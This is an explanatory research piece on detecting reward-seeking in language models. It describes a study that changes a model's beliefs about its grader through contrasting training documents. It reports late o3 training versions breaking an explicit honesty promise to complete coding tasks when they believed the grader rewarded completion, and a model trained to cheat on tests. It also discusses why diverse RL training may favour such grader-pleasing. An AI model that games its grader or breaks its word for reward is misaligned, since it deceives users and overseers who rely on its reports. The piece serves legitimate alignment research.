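A model that tries to please the grader is called a *reward-seeker*. It is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

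1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as preferring one behaviour and another authority as preferring the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

R₁ and R₂ are the shares of cases in which the first and second copies show the behaviour. The gap R₁ − R₂ is 1 for a model that always follows the grader's preference, −1 for one that always follows the other authority's, and 0 for one whose choices depend on neither. The gap works like the correlations in the parity tasks, in that the average share of choices that match the grader's preference is (1 + gap) / 2.

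The parties need opposing preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. When the documents described only one authority, models trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that a fictional EU law required, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

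Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The last column follows from the formula above:

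| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Choices matching the grader's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 58% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 89% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A broader test used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while their choices between other authorities' preferences changed little. The strength of this trend varied across evaluations.

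Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is much better evidence about large models than any parity experiment, but it has limits. The documents changed more than beliefs about the grader. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. A later version might also absorb the documents better. The small change in comparisons without the grader is evidence against this, although a model that favors neither of two authorities would show no gap however much it had absorbed. The results also cover only coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaves.

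### Is pleasing the grader a shortcut or a hard rule?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning, which makes it resemble a shortcut. But in the o3 run it grew stronger late in training, which is more typical of a hard rule. Reward-seeking could be both simple to describe and hard to learn. The parity of 20 bits has a very short description, but a network takes a long time to find it. Similarly, "do whatever the grader rewards" is short to state but useful only to a model that can work out what the grader checks.

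Other work on RL also finds that complex strategies appear late. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple strategies that earn much less than the maximum reward to complex ones that come close to it. An agent trained in a small grid world made this shift in sudden steps.

If reward-seeking is slow to emerge, the variety of training tasks could determine whether it emerges at all. The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied data, which includes examples where the shortcut fails. For example, moving the coin around during training would show the agent that running to the right is not enough. But this remedy may backfire against reward-seeking, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes is more likely to emerge when RL is more diverse.

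Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks, split evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be useful in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can be useful in only 10. A strategy of working out what the grader wants can be useful in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so adding environments weakens the single-environment tricks but not this strategy.

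*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis in a toy model, where training on enough different environments makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it starts out very unlikely. On a log-log plot of the initial probability of reward-seeking against the number of environments, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line, so the number of environments required approximately follows a power law. If the slope were −1, for example, a strategy that was initially 100 times less likely would need 100 times as many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

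By the argument from variety, varied training should favour any skill that is useful everywhere, including arithmetic and careful reading as well as reward-seeking. It is harder to predict whether such training favours reward-seeking over trying to do what the user asked, because both strategies apply to every task. They earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, so the grader's accuracy may matter as much as the variety of the tasks. One could test this by training models for equally long on few or many environments, with accurate or flawed graders, and then giving each model the contrasting documents.
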